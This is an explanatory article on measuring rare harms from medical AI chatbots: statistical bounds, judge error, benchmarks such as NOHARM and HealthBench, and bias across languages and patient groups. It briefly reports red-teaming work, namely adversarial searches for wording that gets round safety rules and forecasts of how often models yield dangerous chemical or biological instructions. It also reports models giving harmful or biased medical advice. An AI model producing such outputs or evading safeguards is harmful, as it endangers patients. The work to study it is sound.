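Researchers know which outputs are flawed when they plant the errors themselves, but not in an ordinary test. A mistake that affects one conversation in 10,000 will probably not occur in a test of a few thousand. If it does, the judge may pass it, or flag it along with so many acceptable answers that nobody notices. Running more test conversations makes the mistake more likely to occur, but doesn't make the judge better at detecting it.

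### What a clean test result proves

Suppose a system gives 3,000 answers in a test and none is harmful. The true rate of harm could still be well above zero. If each answer independently has a probability *p* of being harmful, the chance that all *n* answers are harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

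When *p* is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is very close to e^(−pn). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so pn ≈ 3 and

p ≈ 3 / n

When a test finds no harmful answers, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the harm rate at about 3 divided by the number of conversations tested. For 3,000 clean conversations the bound is 1 in 1,000, so a million conversations could still include up to 1,000 harmful answers. A harm that occurs in 1 in 10,000 conversations has a 74% chance of never appearing in a test of that size, though it would occur about 100 times in a million conversations.

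The calculation is valid only if someone recognises every harmful answer. If a judge with sensitivity *s* checks the answers, the chance that an answer is both harmful and flagged is p × s, and the bound becomes 3 / (n × s). At a sensitivity of 25%, about what the fact-by-fact pipeline of Fox and colleagues achieved on omissions, 3,000 tests with no flagged answers show only that the rate of harmful answers is below about 1 in 250, or 4,000 in a million conversations.

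Even this bound requires clinicians to review the flagged answers. At the pipeline's 2.7% false-alarm rate, 3,000 harmless answers would produce about 81 flags, and clinicians would have to read them all and find no real harm.

The tests must also be independent, and in medical test sets they often aren't. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 1,100 items from 100 cases, each in its original form and in ten variants with changed details. Results on versions of the same case were similar, with an intraclass correlation of 0.5 to 0.85. The standard correction for such clustering divides the number of tests by 1 + (11 − 1) × the correlation, which leaves the equivalent of only 116 to 183 independent tests. If severe harm clustered to the same degree, finding none in all 1,100 items would rule out rates above roughly 1 in 40 to 1 in 60, instead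 of the 1 in 367 that the rule of three gives for 1,100 independent tests. Running every case five times creates the same problem.

Showing that a harm occurs in fewer than 1 in 10,000 answers takes 30,000 independent tests with perfect checking, and 120,000 with a judge that catches a quarter of the harms.

### Ninety real harms among ten thousand flags

Now suppose the test is large enough. A system gives a million answers, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful. The judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, which makes it better than most of those described so far.

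| | Harmful | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| Judge does not flag | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The judge finds 90 of the 100 harmful answers, but only those 90 of its 10,089 flags are correct, a positive predictive value of 0.9%. A clinician who spent ten minutes on each flag would need about 1,700 hours to review them all, or nearly 19 hours for each harmful answer found. For half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009%.

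Positive predictive value therefore doesn't carry over from one setting to another. The Mayo Clinic's judge was correct in 87% of its flags because 28% of the responses it graded were incorrect. If only 1 response in 10,000 were incorrect, a judge with the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate would be correct in only about one flag in 600.

The same arithmetic affects estimates of how common a harm is. The judge in the table flags 1% of answers although only 0.01% are harmful, so its raw count is about 100 times too high. If its false-alarm rate rose to 1.1%, perhaps because users had started asking longer questions, it would flag 1,000 more answers, ten times the number of real harms. Correcting for a judge's errors requires knowing its false-alarm rate far more precisely than most studies measure it.

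Checking a random sample by hand doesn't help much either. The ten harmful answers the judge missed are scattered among nearly a million others, so a clinician would have to read about 99,000 unflagged answers to find one.

When a label is rare, raw agreement between two judges can be as misleading as raw agreement between a judge and clinicians. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) had three small open models label answers to mental health questions, including whether each answer suggested laboratory tests or a specialist. Each model found few answers that did. Each pair of models gave the same label at least 96% of the time, but kappa was 0.000 for two of the three pairs.

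### What NOHARM counts

One response to these problems is to count severe errors directly on cases where they are likely. NOHARM does this with cases from written consultations in which primary care doctors at Stanford asked specialists for advice. For each case, eight language models suggested good and bad courses of action. Physicians condensed the 17,278 suggestions to 4,249 actions, and three physicians independently rated each action from 1 (taking it could cause severe harm) to 9 (leaving it out could cause severe harm). Wu and colleagues counted an action as severe only if all three physicians did.

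The LLM judge looks for each listed action in the system's answer, much as the fact-by-fact methods look for each fact in a note, so it doesn't have to decide what is dangerous. On 1,410 labels from three physicians, its average weighted kappa with them was 0.80, compared with 0.78 between physicians.

Wu and colleagues tested 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical references before answering. The share of cases with at least one potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across these systems, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. They also scored an imaginary doctor who recommends nothing, and this approach had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any system. The other 63% of cases contained no action whose omission all three physicians considered severe, so the highest system error rate, 24.6%, is worse than it first appears.

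Wu and colleagues describe these rates as indicators for their chosen cases, not as estimates of how often patients would be harmed. The judge was strict and often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Harm would also require a doctor to follow the answer as if it were complete. However, requiring three physicians to agree will have excluded some errors that two of them considered severe.

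These errors are also far from rare. Testing on a hundred difficult cases is enough to show that one system makes severe errors in 3% of them and another in 25%, but not whether either system makes some other mistake once in 10,000 conversations.

NOHARM relies on physicians to rate harm, and *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) proposes using a jury of LLM judges to do this on a larger scale. That would make it cheaper to add cases, but the severity ratings would then depend on whether models recognise severe harm, which the physicians' ratings were meant to determine.

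### Severity weights and worst-case scores

Leaderboards usually report a single score. If that score is an ordinary average, a forgotten follow-up call and a fatal dose lower it by similar amounts. One remedy is to give severe errors more weight, as NOHARM does by weighting mild, moderate and severe harms in the ratio 1:8:24.

Weighting errors by severity can change a ranking. Suppose System A makes 100 mild errors on a test and no severe ones, while System B makes 40 mild errors and 10 severe ones. B ranks first by number of errors because it makes half as many. NOHARM's weights count a severe error as 24 mild ones, so A's weighted total is 100 and B's is 40 + 240 = 280, which puts A first. A ranks first whenever a severe error counts for more than six mild ones.

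Somebody therefore has to choose the weights, and the choice can change which system ranks first. Wu and colleagues tried a grid of possible weights and took the lowest set at which small changes hardly affected the ranking. This makes the ranking stable, but it isn't evidence that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one. They also put the weights into an F1 score, which combines how much of a system's advice is appropriate with how much of the appropriate advice it gives. Enough good advice elsewhere can still offset a severe error in this score, so the share of cases with a severe error is a more useful measure of safety.

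Another remedy is to ask the same question several times and keep only the worst score. Suppose that System C always scores 0.80, while System D scores 0.90 on 95% of attempts and −0.3 on the other 5%. D has the higher average, 0.84. In ten attempts, though, D has a 40% chance of at least one bad answer, and its expected worst score is

0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × (−0.3) ≈ 0.42

C's worst score is still 0.80, so the ranking reverses.

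Wu and colleagues did something similar with the ten variants of each case, in which physicians had made changes, such as adding an item to the medical history, that should not affect the specialist's recommendations. Every system's worst score fell as the number of variants grew, but the clinical search tools' scores fell less than the general models' did. Some of this fall would happen even if a system answered the identical case eleven times, because the worst of many scores is usually lower than a single score. The difference between the two kinds of system is better evidence that irrelevant details affect some systems more than others.

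Worst-case scores are useful for exposing unreliable systems, but they often miss very rare failures. If D gave its bad answer once in 10,000 attempts instead of once in 20, ten attempts would have a 0.1% chance of including it, and D would look better than C on both measures.

### How often crisis conversations occur

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives some of the few published estimates of how often dangerous situations arise in real use. Its figures cover all ChatGPT users in an average week.

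| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The suicide figure for users counts explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

These small percentages represent many people. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users. If the percentages had stayed the same, about 630,000 people a week would show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.35 million would show signs of suicidal planning or intent.

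These figures are rates of people in difficulty, and the rate of harmful replies also depends on how often ChatGPT responds badly. For example, if 1% of its replies to messages with suicidal signs were harmful, the overall rate would be 0.05% × 1%, or 1 in 200,000 messages. A random sample of 3,000 messages would contain only one or two with such signs, too few to judge how the model handles them.

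To make its estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the signs of distress and to good and bad responses, had outside clinicians review them, and used them to measure real traffic. It warns that small differences in measurement can change the results significantly, and that the estimates may change materially as its methods improve. The post doesn't give the detection system's sensitivity or false-alarm rate. A false-alarm rate of 0.01% would produce the entire figure for messages with signs of psychosis or mania, even if no such messages existed. The estimates are therefore best read as orders of magnitude.

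Because the conversations are so rare, OpenAI also tests its models on sets of difficult ones, which produce much higher failure rates by design. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), LLM judges found no disallowed content in 27.3% of the August 2025 model's responses to the mental health set and in 92.6% of the October model's. The addendum says that OpenAI built the sets around cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses, and that the error rates don't represent average traffic.

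The size of the improvement doesn't necessarily carry over to real use either. On the difficult mental health conversations, the share of unsatisfactory responses fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%. In real traffic, OpenAI estimated the reduction between the same two model versions at 65%. Part of the difference may come from choosing cases that the older model got wrong, since almost any change would improve its score on those. For suicide and self-harm, however, the reduction was slightly smaller on the difficult conversations (61%) than in real traffic (65%).

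Clinicians compared the October model with the older GPT-4o and found 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses across the three areas. They agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable, so the reference labels for these conversations are uncertain too.

Later reports focus more on the quality of responses than on the number of people at risk. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* summarises a Wall Street Journal report from October 2026. The article gives OpenAI's figure that newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86% for an earlier model. If each response had a 1% chance of failure, independent of the others, a conversation with 50 responses would have a 39% chance of including at least one failure. In practice, failures probably cluster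 in certain conversations, so fewer conversations would be affected, but those affected would contain more failures on average.

An outside test suggests that a detection system can also miss obvious cases. ChatGPT's version for teenagers is supposed to alert parents to dangerous conversations. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, but no alerts arrived.

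OpenAI disputes the result. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, the company said linking accounts and activating alerts can take hours, so the testers may have finished before the alerts were active. Common Sense Media, the non-profit behind the test, replied that some accounts had been linked for long enough and that none had produced a timely alert. Notifications arrived only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics.

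If alerts had been active on 12 independent accounts and none had been sent, the 95% upper bound on the system's sensitivity would be about 22%. But the two sides disagree about how many accounts had active alerts. A dozen tests can reveal this kind of failure because the testers supplied the dangerous conversations themselves rather than waiting for them to occur.

### Choosing cases where harm is more likely

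Enriched sampling, which means testing more of the risky cases than would occur naturally, can make a rare harm measurable with a modest number of tests.

OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages, or 1 in 2,000, show signs of suicide risk. If a developer tests 3,000 such messages and clinicians find no harmful reply, the rule of three puts the rate of harm among these messages below about 1 in 1,000. They then add less than 1/1,000 × 1/2,000, or 1 in 2 million, to the rate of harm across all messages. Random sampling from all messages would need 6 million tests with no harmful reply to reach the same bound.

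The calculation assumes that the test messages are typical of real messages with suicidal signs, which deliberately difficult ones aren't, and that the estimate of 1 in 2,000 is about right. Even if both are true, the result doesn't measure harm in other conversations, such as one in which a patient casually mentions the wrong dose of a blood thinner.

Evaluators can also use a judge to select the answers that clinicians review. In the earlier example, nearly 1 in 100 of the judge's 10,089 flagged answers is harmful, compared with 1 in 10,000 answers overall. A clinician who reads 1,000 flagged answers can therefore expect to find about nine harmful ones, while 1,000 answers picked at random might include none. But clinicians who review only flagged answers will never see a type of harm that the judge doesn't flag. Reviewing some unflagged answers too gives them a chance to find such harms,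 though a small one if the harms are rare.

### Searching for failures

In adversarial search, a person or program tries to make the system fail, keeps the attempts that come closest, and varies them. This can uncover failures in hours that would take ordinary users months to reach.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that searches for model failures can find ones so unusual that no real user would ever cause them, and can miss common ones by looking in the wrong place or stopping too early. The method assumes that the search covers the mistakes real users will make. A search for clever wording that gets round safety rules, for example, may never include a confused patient who gives symptoms in the wrong order.

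A successful search therefore proves that a failure is possible but doesn't show how often it happens. When an LLM judge decides which attempts succeeded, the results also include the judge's false alarms. In 10,000 attempts, a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce about 100 apparent failures even if the system never failed.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest questions

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, developed a way to estimate the risk from untested questions. The same question can produce a safe answer on one attempt and a harmful one on the next, so their method uses each question's probability of producing a harmful answer, which they call its elicitation probability. A question that looks safe after one attempt may still produce a harmful answer about once in 1,000 attempts.

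The method measures this probability for every question in a test set, then uses the ten highest values to calculate how quickly the risk rises towards the extreme. The following numbers are invented.

| How rare questions this risky are | Probability of a harmful answer | Written as a power of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 | 10^−4 |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 1,000 | 10^−3 |
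| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 180 | 10^−2.25 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 50 | 10^−1.69 |

Between the two measured rows, the exponent shrinks by a quarter, from 4 to 3. The forecast assumes the same proportional drop each time questions become ten times rarer. The researchers convert each probability *p* to a score, −log(−log p). The highest scores should lie on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of questions. Extreme value theory, the statistics of extremes such as record floods, gives reasons to expect such a line under fairly general conditions.

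The researchers tested the forecasts on attempts to get instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances from several now-old Claude models. When they used 900 questions to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all combinations of test size and deployment size. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, while a simpler one that fitted a curve to all the questions did so 72% of the time.

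They also calculated the chance of at least one harmful answer across all questions:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The chance of at least one harmful answer can be high even when no single question is very risky. If each of a million questions has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63%.

The main assumption is that test questions and real ones come from the same source. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing the test questions from past conversations or a small trial release. They acknowledge that people trying to misuse a model may adapt their questions to it, and that others may start using it in new settings. Simulated patients are a poor basis for such a forecast because they tend to describe their symptoms more completely than real patients. The method also assumes that the ten highest values fall in the range where the straight line holds,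 and those ten can change with the test set.

Using the method for medical advice would be harder than these experiments suggest. In most of them, the researchers calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence directly from the model, which is quick and needs no judge, but harmful medical advice can take countless forms. In a smaller, more realistic experiment, they sampled 100 to 500 answers to each question and searched them for a telltale keyword. Doing this for 10,000 questions would take at least a million answers. The researchers suggest reducing the work by dropping low-risk questions early, or by importance sampling, which deliberately generates more of the suspicious answers and then corrects for their extra frequency.

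Replacing the keyword with an LLM judge would bring back the problem of false alarms. If the judge had a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, a completely safe question would appear to produce harm 1% of the time, and a question with a true probability of 1 in 1,000 would appear to do so 1.09% of the time. If the false-alarm rate varied between questions, the ten highest values could come from the questions with the most false alarms, not the most harm. The method is better suited to harms that a precise rule can detect, such as a dose above a fixed limit, than to harms that depend on a judge's opinion.

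## How differences between patient groups go unmeasured

A harm that is rare across all patients can be common in one patient group. A patient group is a set of people who share a trait that may change how well a system serves them, such as language, dialect, age, race or income. Testers can miss the harm if few or none of their cases come from that group, if the rubric assumes another country's health system, if the judge is less accurate in the group's language, or if they report only an average across all patients.

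### Patients missing from the test cases

Most safety tests are in English and are run on the most capable models. Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026), in *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, looked at what such tests would miss in northern Nigeria, where many people speak Hausa and may rely on small models that run without an internet connection. They wrote 12 questions about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis, each in English and Hausa. One was about a child with malaria who couldn't drink, which is an emergency. Another was whether a tuberculosis patient who felt well after two months could stop a six-month treatment.

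Five small models and one frontier model, accessed through Google's Gemini service, answered the questions. Two fluent Hausa speakers scored the 128 responses against Nigerian treatment guidelines. A correct answer received 2, a partially correct answer 1, a wrong or unintelligible answer 0, and a harmful answer −1.

| Models | Average score in English | Average score in Hausa |
|---|---|---|
| Five small models | 1.57 | −0.03 |
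| Frontier model | 2.00 | 1.75 |

A developer who tested the small models only in English would have found them fairly good. Raters judged 5% of their English responses harmful, compared with 38% of their Hausa responses, or 25% after the researchers settled disputed cases. Some replies were in Swahili, an unrelated language. The two medically trained models did no better in Hausa than general models of similar size. The frontier model gave no harmful answers in either language, so the problem isn't Hausa itself. However, the study included only one such model, and some of its responses are missing because of service errors.

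The two raters' kappa on whether a response was harmful was only 0.22, and nearly all their disagreements concerned garbled or evasive replies to emergencies. One rater counted a reply as harmful if it failed to send a patient to hospital, while the other counted only dangerous content. This matters for anyone writing a rubric, because Gabriel and colleagues had not foreseen the difference, and an LLM judge given the same instructions would also have had to choose between these definitions without guidance.

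### Rubrics written for another country

A test can include the right patients and still grade the answers by the wrong standard. In *Beyond the Rubric*, Dey and colleagues (2025) used HealthBench to test Myna Bolo, a WhatsApp chatbot that gives women in an underserved community in Mumbai information about sexual and reproductive health. The chatbot answered 244 of the 330 questions they selected. Its scores were consistently low, although local healthcare providers had rated several of the answers highly. Two of the researchers examined why, and the paper describes seven cases.

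| Question | Myna Bolo's answer | What the rubric required |
|---|---|---|
| Is breastfeeding in public legal? | No law in India forbids it; a shawl can give privacy | US legal protections and differences between countries |
| Which fish are safe in pregnancy? | Low-mercury fish common in India, such as rohu and katla | A list of fish sold mainly in the US |
| What does it cost to have an IUD fitted? | Free in government hospitals; private fees vary | US insurance cover and a price in dollars |
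| What are the warning signs for "heavy bleed 48"? | Advice for 48 hours of bleeding | Advice for a woman aged 48 |

The judge applied the rubric as written, so a more accurate judge wouldn't fix these scores. Checking the judge against clinicians wouldn't reveal the problem either if the clinicians used the same rubric.

Some of the low scores are easier to defend. A woman who was depressed two weeks after giving birth asked for medicines, perhaps herbal ones. Myna Bolo suggested herbal tea, warm milk, meditation and seeing a doctor, while the rubric called for examples of antidepressants. The chatbot's designers had built it not to recommend drugs, but a clinician could still reasonably find the answer weak. Many of the questions also gave no location, so a chatbot for the general public would have no reason to assume the user was in India. Dey and colleagues don't say how many of the 244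 scores they consider unfair, and they worked with the charity that runs the chatbot.

To adapt HealthBench for Japan, Hisada and colleagues replaced foreign emergency numbers with 119, for example, and American blood pressure stages with those of the Japanese guideline. Changing names was sometimes not enough. In a case about cough syrup, substituting the Japanese product without rewriting the criterion would have penalised an accurate statement about its ingredients. The adaptation reduced false penalties by 7.1 percentage points among the criteria that deduct points, but changed the average score over 18 models by only 0.027.

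*Filling in the Clinical Gaps in Benchmark* (2025), an earlier study of HealthBench in Japan, classified all 5,000 scenarios and their criteria. It reports that the topics often carry over to Japan, but the standards for a good answer depend heavily on local practice.

### A judge that is less accurate for one group

Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers to each of two groups. The judge has no false alarms, but its sensitivity is 80% for Group A and 40% for Group B.

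| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 20 | 40 |
| Judge's sensitivity | 80% | 40% |
| Harmful answers flagged | 16 | 16 |
| Harmful answers missed | 4 | 24 |
| Harm rate according to the judge | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| True harm rate | 2% | 4% |

The judge reports the same harm rate for both groups, although Group B suffers twice as much harm. A larger test would only make the false result look more certain.

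Unequal false-alarm rates cause the opposite mistake, making a system appear to treat one group far worse when it treats both equally. In an example where 2% of answers are harmful in both groups, the judge might catch 80% of the harmful answers in each. If its false-alarm rate was 1% for one group and 5% for the other, it would flag about 26 answers per 1,000 in the first group and 65 in the second.

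*HealMed* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on medical text. It describes a benchmark of 1,000 items in each of nine languages. Medical experts checked every translation. For open-ended questions, an LLM judge scored answers from 1 to 5 on five criteria, including completeness and safety. The researchers compared the judge with medical experts in three languages, using 45 answers in each.

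| Language | Experts' average | Judge's average | Judge within one point of experts | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thai | 3.84 | 3.85 | 95.6% | 0.77 |
| Chinese | 4.36 | 3.92 | 88.9% | 0.56 |
| Japanese | 4.68 | 3.93 | 64.4% | 0.11 |

Concordance is 1 when two raters give identical scores. The judge's average scores were about the same in all three languages, while the experts' averages differed by 0.84 points. The researchers had picked questions to cover a range of scores, which may explain the judge's similar averages. Different experts scored each language, so the Japanese experts may have been more generous. Their high marks left little variation between answers, which also lowers concordance.

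Even so, it is surprising that the judge did best in Thai. The study classes Thai as a lower-resource language, meaning that less digital text is available in it, and Japanese as a higher-resource one. Developers therefore can't assume that a judge is accurate in a language just because models were trained on a lot of text in it.

The largest losses in the benchmark are in Swahili and Zulu, where the researchers didn't compare the judge with experts. The judge scored 47.2% of Swahili answers and 59.7% of Zulu answers below 3, compared with 10.3% in English. At least part of this gap is real, because models also did worse on multiple-choice and classification questions, which need no judge. Average accuracy on those was 15.4 points lower in Swahili than in English and 28.9 points lower in Zulu. Accuracy fell much less for the five commercial models, which averaged 1.9 to 5.5 points lower in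 Thai, Swahili and Zulu than in the other six languages. It is unknown how many unsafe Zulu answers the judge scored as safe.

Judges can do well outside English when the task is narrower. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) compares a GPT-5.4 mini judge with trained annotators on 3,864 rubric items, half in English and half in Chinese. The judge agreed with the annotators on 96.1% of the English items and 94.7% of the Chinese ones. This suggests that a judge that is weak at scoring answers out of five may still be reliable at checking specific criteria, although both languages are well represented online and all the answers came from one model.

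Evidence on African languages comes mostly from outside medicine. In *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), native speakers of ten African languages and GPT-5.2 scored the same language lessons. The speakers usually gave higher marks, and the scores differed more in Yoruba and Zulu than in some other languages. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a judge agreed with a native Swahili speaker 95% of the time on whether English and Swahili responses meant the same thing. In one disagreement, the English response said "they're still learning" and the Swahili said that it is just childishness. The judge treated them as similar, but the speaker found the Swahili harsher. A judge with the same weakness could pass a reply that a patient would find insulting.

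*Benchmarking Sociolinguistic Diversity in Swahili NLP* (2025) tested models that classified Swahili health text, for instance by the writer's anxiety or trust. They did at least 20% to 30% worse than an English model did on a similar but not identical test. Classification is a different task from judging, but both require a model to understand what the writer meant.

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) found 650 language-technology papers that mention LLM judges and only 33 that use them in multilingual or low-resource settings. According to the survey, judges often overestimate performance in low-resource languages, but the judge in *AFRILANGTUTOR* was usually too strict. A developer therefore can't correct the scores by applying the same adjustment to every language.

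There is no direct evidence for many patient groups. None of these studies measures how often a judge misses a harmful medical answer in Swahili, Zulu, Hausa, Yoruba, Hindi or Marathi. Myna Bolo also works in Hindi and Marathi, but Dey and colleagues tested it only in English. Gabriel and colleagues cite a safety benchmark in twelve South Asian languages, but it doesn't test whether medical advice is correct. There are no judge results for medical conversations in African American Vernacular English, or in Nigerian Pidgin, which has about 120 million speakers according to *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* (2026). These studies also don't compare a judge's sensitivity across English-speaking patients of different ages, races, incomes or literacy levels. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* covers 49 studies, only one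 of which assessed demographic fairness.

### How an average hides a group

A perfectly accurate judge can still leave a group's problem unnoticed. Suppose a system harms 1% of patients in every group, and an update raises the rate to 10% in a group that makes up 2% of the test cases. The overall rate becomes

0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 10% = 1.18%

If a model's rate of harmful answers rises from 1% to 10% for a patient group that makes up 60 of a test's 3,000 cases, and stays at 1% for everyone else, the expected number of harmful answers in the group rises from 0.6 to 6. The expected total rises only from 30 to about 35, well within the range that chance alone would produce. A reviewer would not notice the increase from the overall rate alone, but would probably notice it by looking at the group's 60 cases separately.

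Averages can also hide a change in the kind of mistake a system makes. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) changed the wording of patients' messages but not the medical facts. They used questions from 61 fictional cancer patients, whose case summaries GPT-4 had generated, and 147 Reddit posts asking for medical advice. They made nine changes to each, such as adding typos, swapping the patient's gender or making the language more dramatic. GPT-4 and three other models answered, and one of the four also recorded whether each answer advised the patient to manage at home, see a clinician, or have a test or similar service.

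The researchers also sent the unchanged messages more than once and subtracted the variation they found. The following figures are averages over all four models, in percentage points above the level expected from repetition alone.

| Change to the message | Advice on managing at home changed | Wrongly advised to manage at home |
|---|---|---|
| More dramatic language | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| More uncertain language | 9.8 | 2.3 |
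| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| Typos added | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces added | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, even though more patients who needed care were told to stay home. Gourabathina told MIT News that failing to recommend a necessary visit is much more harmful than recommending an unnecessary one, but both errors lower overall accuracy by the same amount.

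Women fared worse than men on several measures. After the researchers added extra spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for women than for men. Removing all mention of gender didn't solve the problem, because the models' advice also differed by the gender they inferred from the rest of the message.

The researchers also tested 1,333 written cases in several formats, including simulated conversations. Average accuracy did fall on these cases, by 5 to 9 points depending on the change and the format. Marzyeh Ghassemi, another of the researchers, told MIT News that the same changes did not affect human clinicians in follow-up work, which was still under review. All four models are now old. Gourabathina and colleagues present the results as evidence that the models' advice is sensitive to irrelevant details, but they don't claim that any particular change will always shift it in the same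 direction.

### When a different judge finds the opposite

Gourabathina and colleagues used a small model, Llama-3-8B, to record what each answer advised. They checked its output by hand, but its mistakes could still explain some of the measured differences. Liu and colleagues, whose three small judges barely agreed on mental health answers, tested this risk with the same three questions about managing at home, seeing a clinician and having tests.

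One study generated simulated patients of different races and genders and rewrote their messages in different styles. Three models produced 29,256 answers, which LLM judges graded. The Llama judge marked nearly every answer as advising the patient to see a clinician, but the Llama and OLMo judges agreed on this only 16% of the time. Across all three treatment questions, the average kappa between judges was 0.118.

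The two judges' grades also showed opposite effects of writing style. Among patients who wrote simply, the system recommended more visits to those who left out details than to those who included them, according to the OLMo judge's grades, but fewer according to the Qwen judge's. Both judges graded the same answers, and both differences were statistically significant. A study using only one of these judges could therefore have reported a significant effect in either direction, depending on the judge. Differences in treatment advice by race and gender were not significant.

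A statistically significant difference between patient groups can still come from judge error, because significance tests account only for chance variation in the answers. If a judge consistently misreads replies to short messages, more data will make the false difference more significant. Liu and colleagues recommend using several judges and reporting how well they agree. This would have exposed the problem here, but without clinicians' labels Liu and colleagues couldn't tell which judge was right. Their judges had only 7 to 13 billion parameters, and larger ones might agree more.

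### Who decides whether an answer is biased

Clinicians' labels don't settle whether an answer is biased when people disagree about what bias is. *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues, 2024) introduced EquityMedQA, a set of 4,619 questions designed to provoke biased answers. Some have a prejudiced premise, and others concern health disparities in the United States or tropical diseases. The researchers, mostly at Google, collected 17,099 ratings of answers from the company's medical model Med-PaLM 2, which is now several years old. The raters were physicians, experts in health equity (the study of unfair differences in health) and members of the public.

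The raters considered six forms of bias, including information that is wrong for some groups, stereotypes, and failure to challenge a prejudiced question. On EquityMedQA, physicians and equity experts reported bias at similar rates, 14.1% and 12.6%. On a separate set of 240 questions, which mixed ordinary medical questions with provocative ones, physicians reported bias in 7.8% of ratings and equity experts in 22.0%. When ratings were combined by majority vote, members of the public reported bias more often than either professional group. Younger members of the public reported more bias than older ones, and Black participants reported more than White participants.

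A judge that matched the physicians perfectly on those 240 questions would therefore report about a third as much bias as the equity experts did. The higher rate isn't necessarily correct. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that members of the public may have noticed things the professionals missed, but may also have reported bias as a precaution when a question required expertise they lacked.

Experts can also miss clear errors. In one study, five physicians and five equity experts rated answers to nine questions about known racial misconceptions in medicine. Med-PaLM 2 repeated a false claim about differences in skin thickness between Black and White patients, and only one rater in each group flagged it. Most raters also accepted answers that recommended outdated kidney function formulas that adjust for race. If the majority verdict became the reference label, an LLM judge's correct flags on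 these answers would count as false alarms.

### Local clinicians and patients as rubric writers

Hisada and colleagues adapted a foreign rubric for Japan with less work than having local clinicians write a new one. GPT-5.5 searched Japanese guidelines and official sources and drafted changes to each criterion. For each one, a specialist then chose whether to accept the draft, keep the plain translation, rewrite the criterion or delete it. The specialists accepted 80.7% of the drafts and rewrote 4.4% of the criteria from scratch.

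Two other physicians reviewed the result without knowing where each criterion had come from, and both approved 93.6% of them. They flagged 14.1% of the criteria that the specialists had left as plain translations, compared with 5.0% of the accepted drafts. The drawback of the saving is that a physician who starts from an American rubric and a model's draft is less likely to think of a danger that neither mentions.

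Patients may not want the same things as clinicians. Dey and colleagues report that women in the community preferred short answers with clear next steps and warning signs, while HealthBench's model answers were often very long, sometimes several hundred words. None of these studies tests how much scores change when patients write some of the criteria, so the case for involving patients rests on the differences between raters in EquityMedQA and on accounts like Dey and colleagues'.

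National guidelines can also make a rubric more precise. Gabriel and colleagues listed statements that each answer must not contain, such as a recommendation to treat malaria with chloroquine, which Nigerian guidelines prohibit for the most dangerous form of the disease. A judge can check for a named drug more easily than it can decide whether advice is appropriate for Nigeria.

### Matched cases and stereotypes

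In a matched test, two cases differ in only one trait, such as the patient's gender. If the AI's advice differs more between the two cases than between repeated runs of the same case, the trait probably affected it. Because both cases describe the same illness, differences in illness between patient groups can't explain the result.

The two answers shouldn't always be identical, since a man and a woman with symptoms of a urinary infection may need different tests. Gourabathina and colleagues excluded conditions specific to one sex, such as ovarian and prostate cancer. Pfohl and colleagues instead asked raters whether the ideal answers would differ before asking whether the pair showed bias. Physicians reported bias in 12.7% of the pairs written by people, and equity experts in 18.3%.

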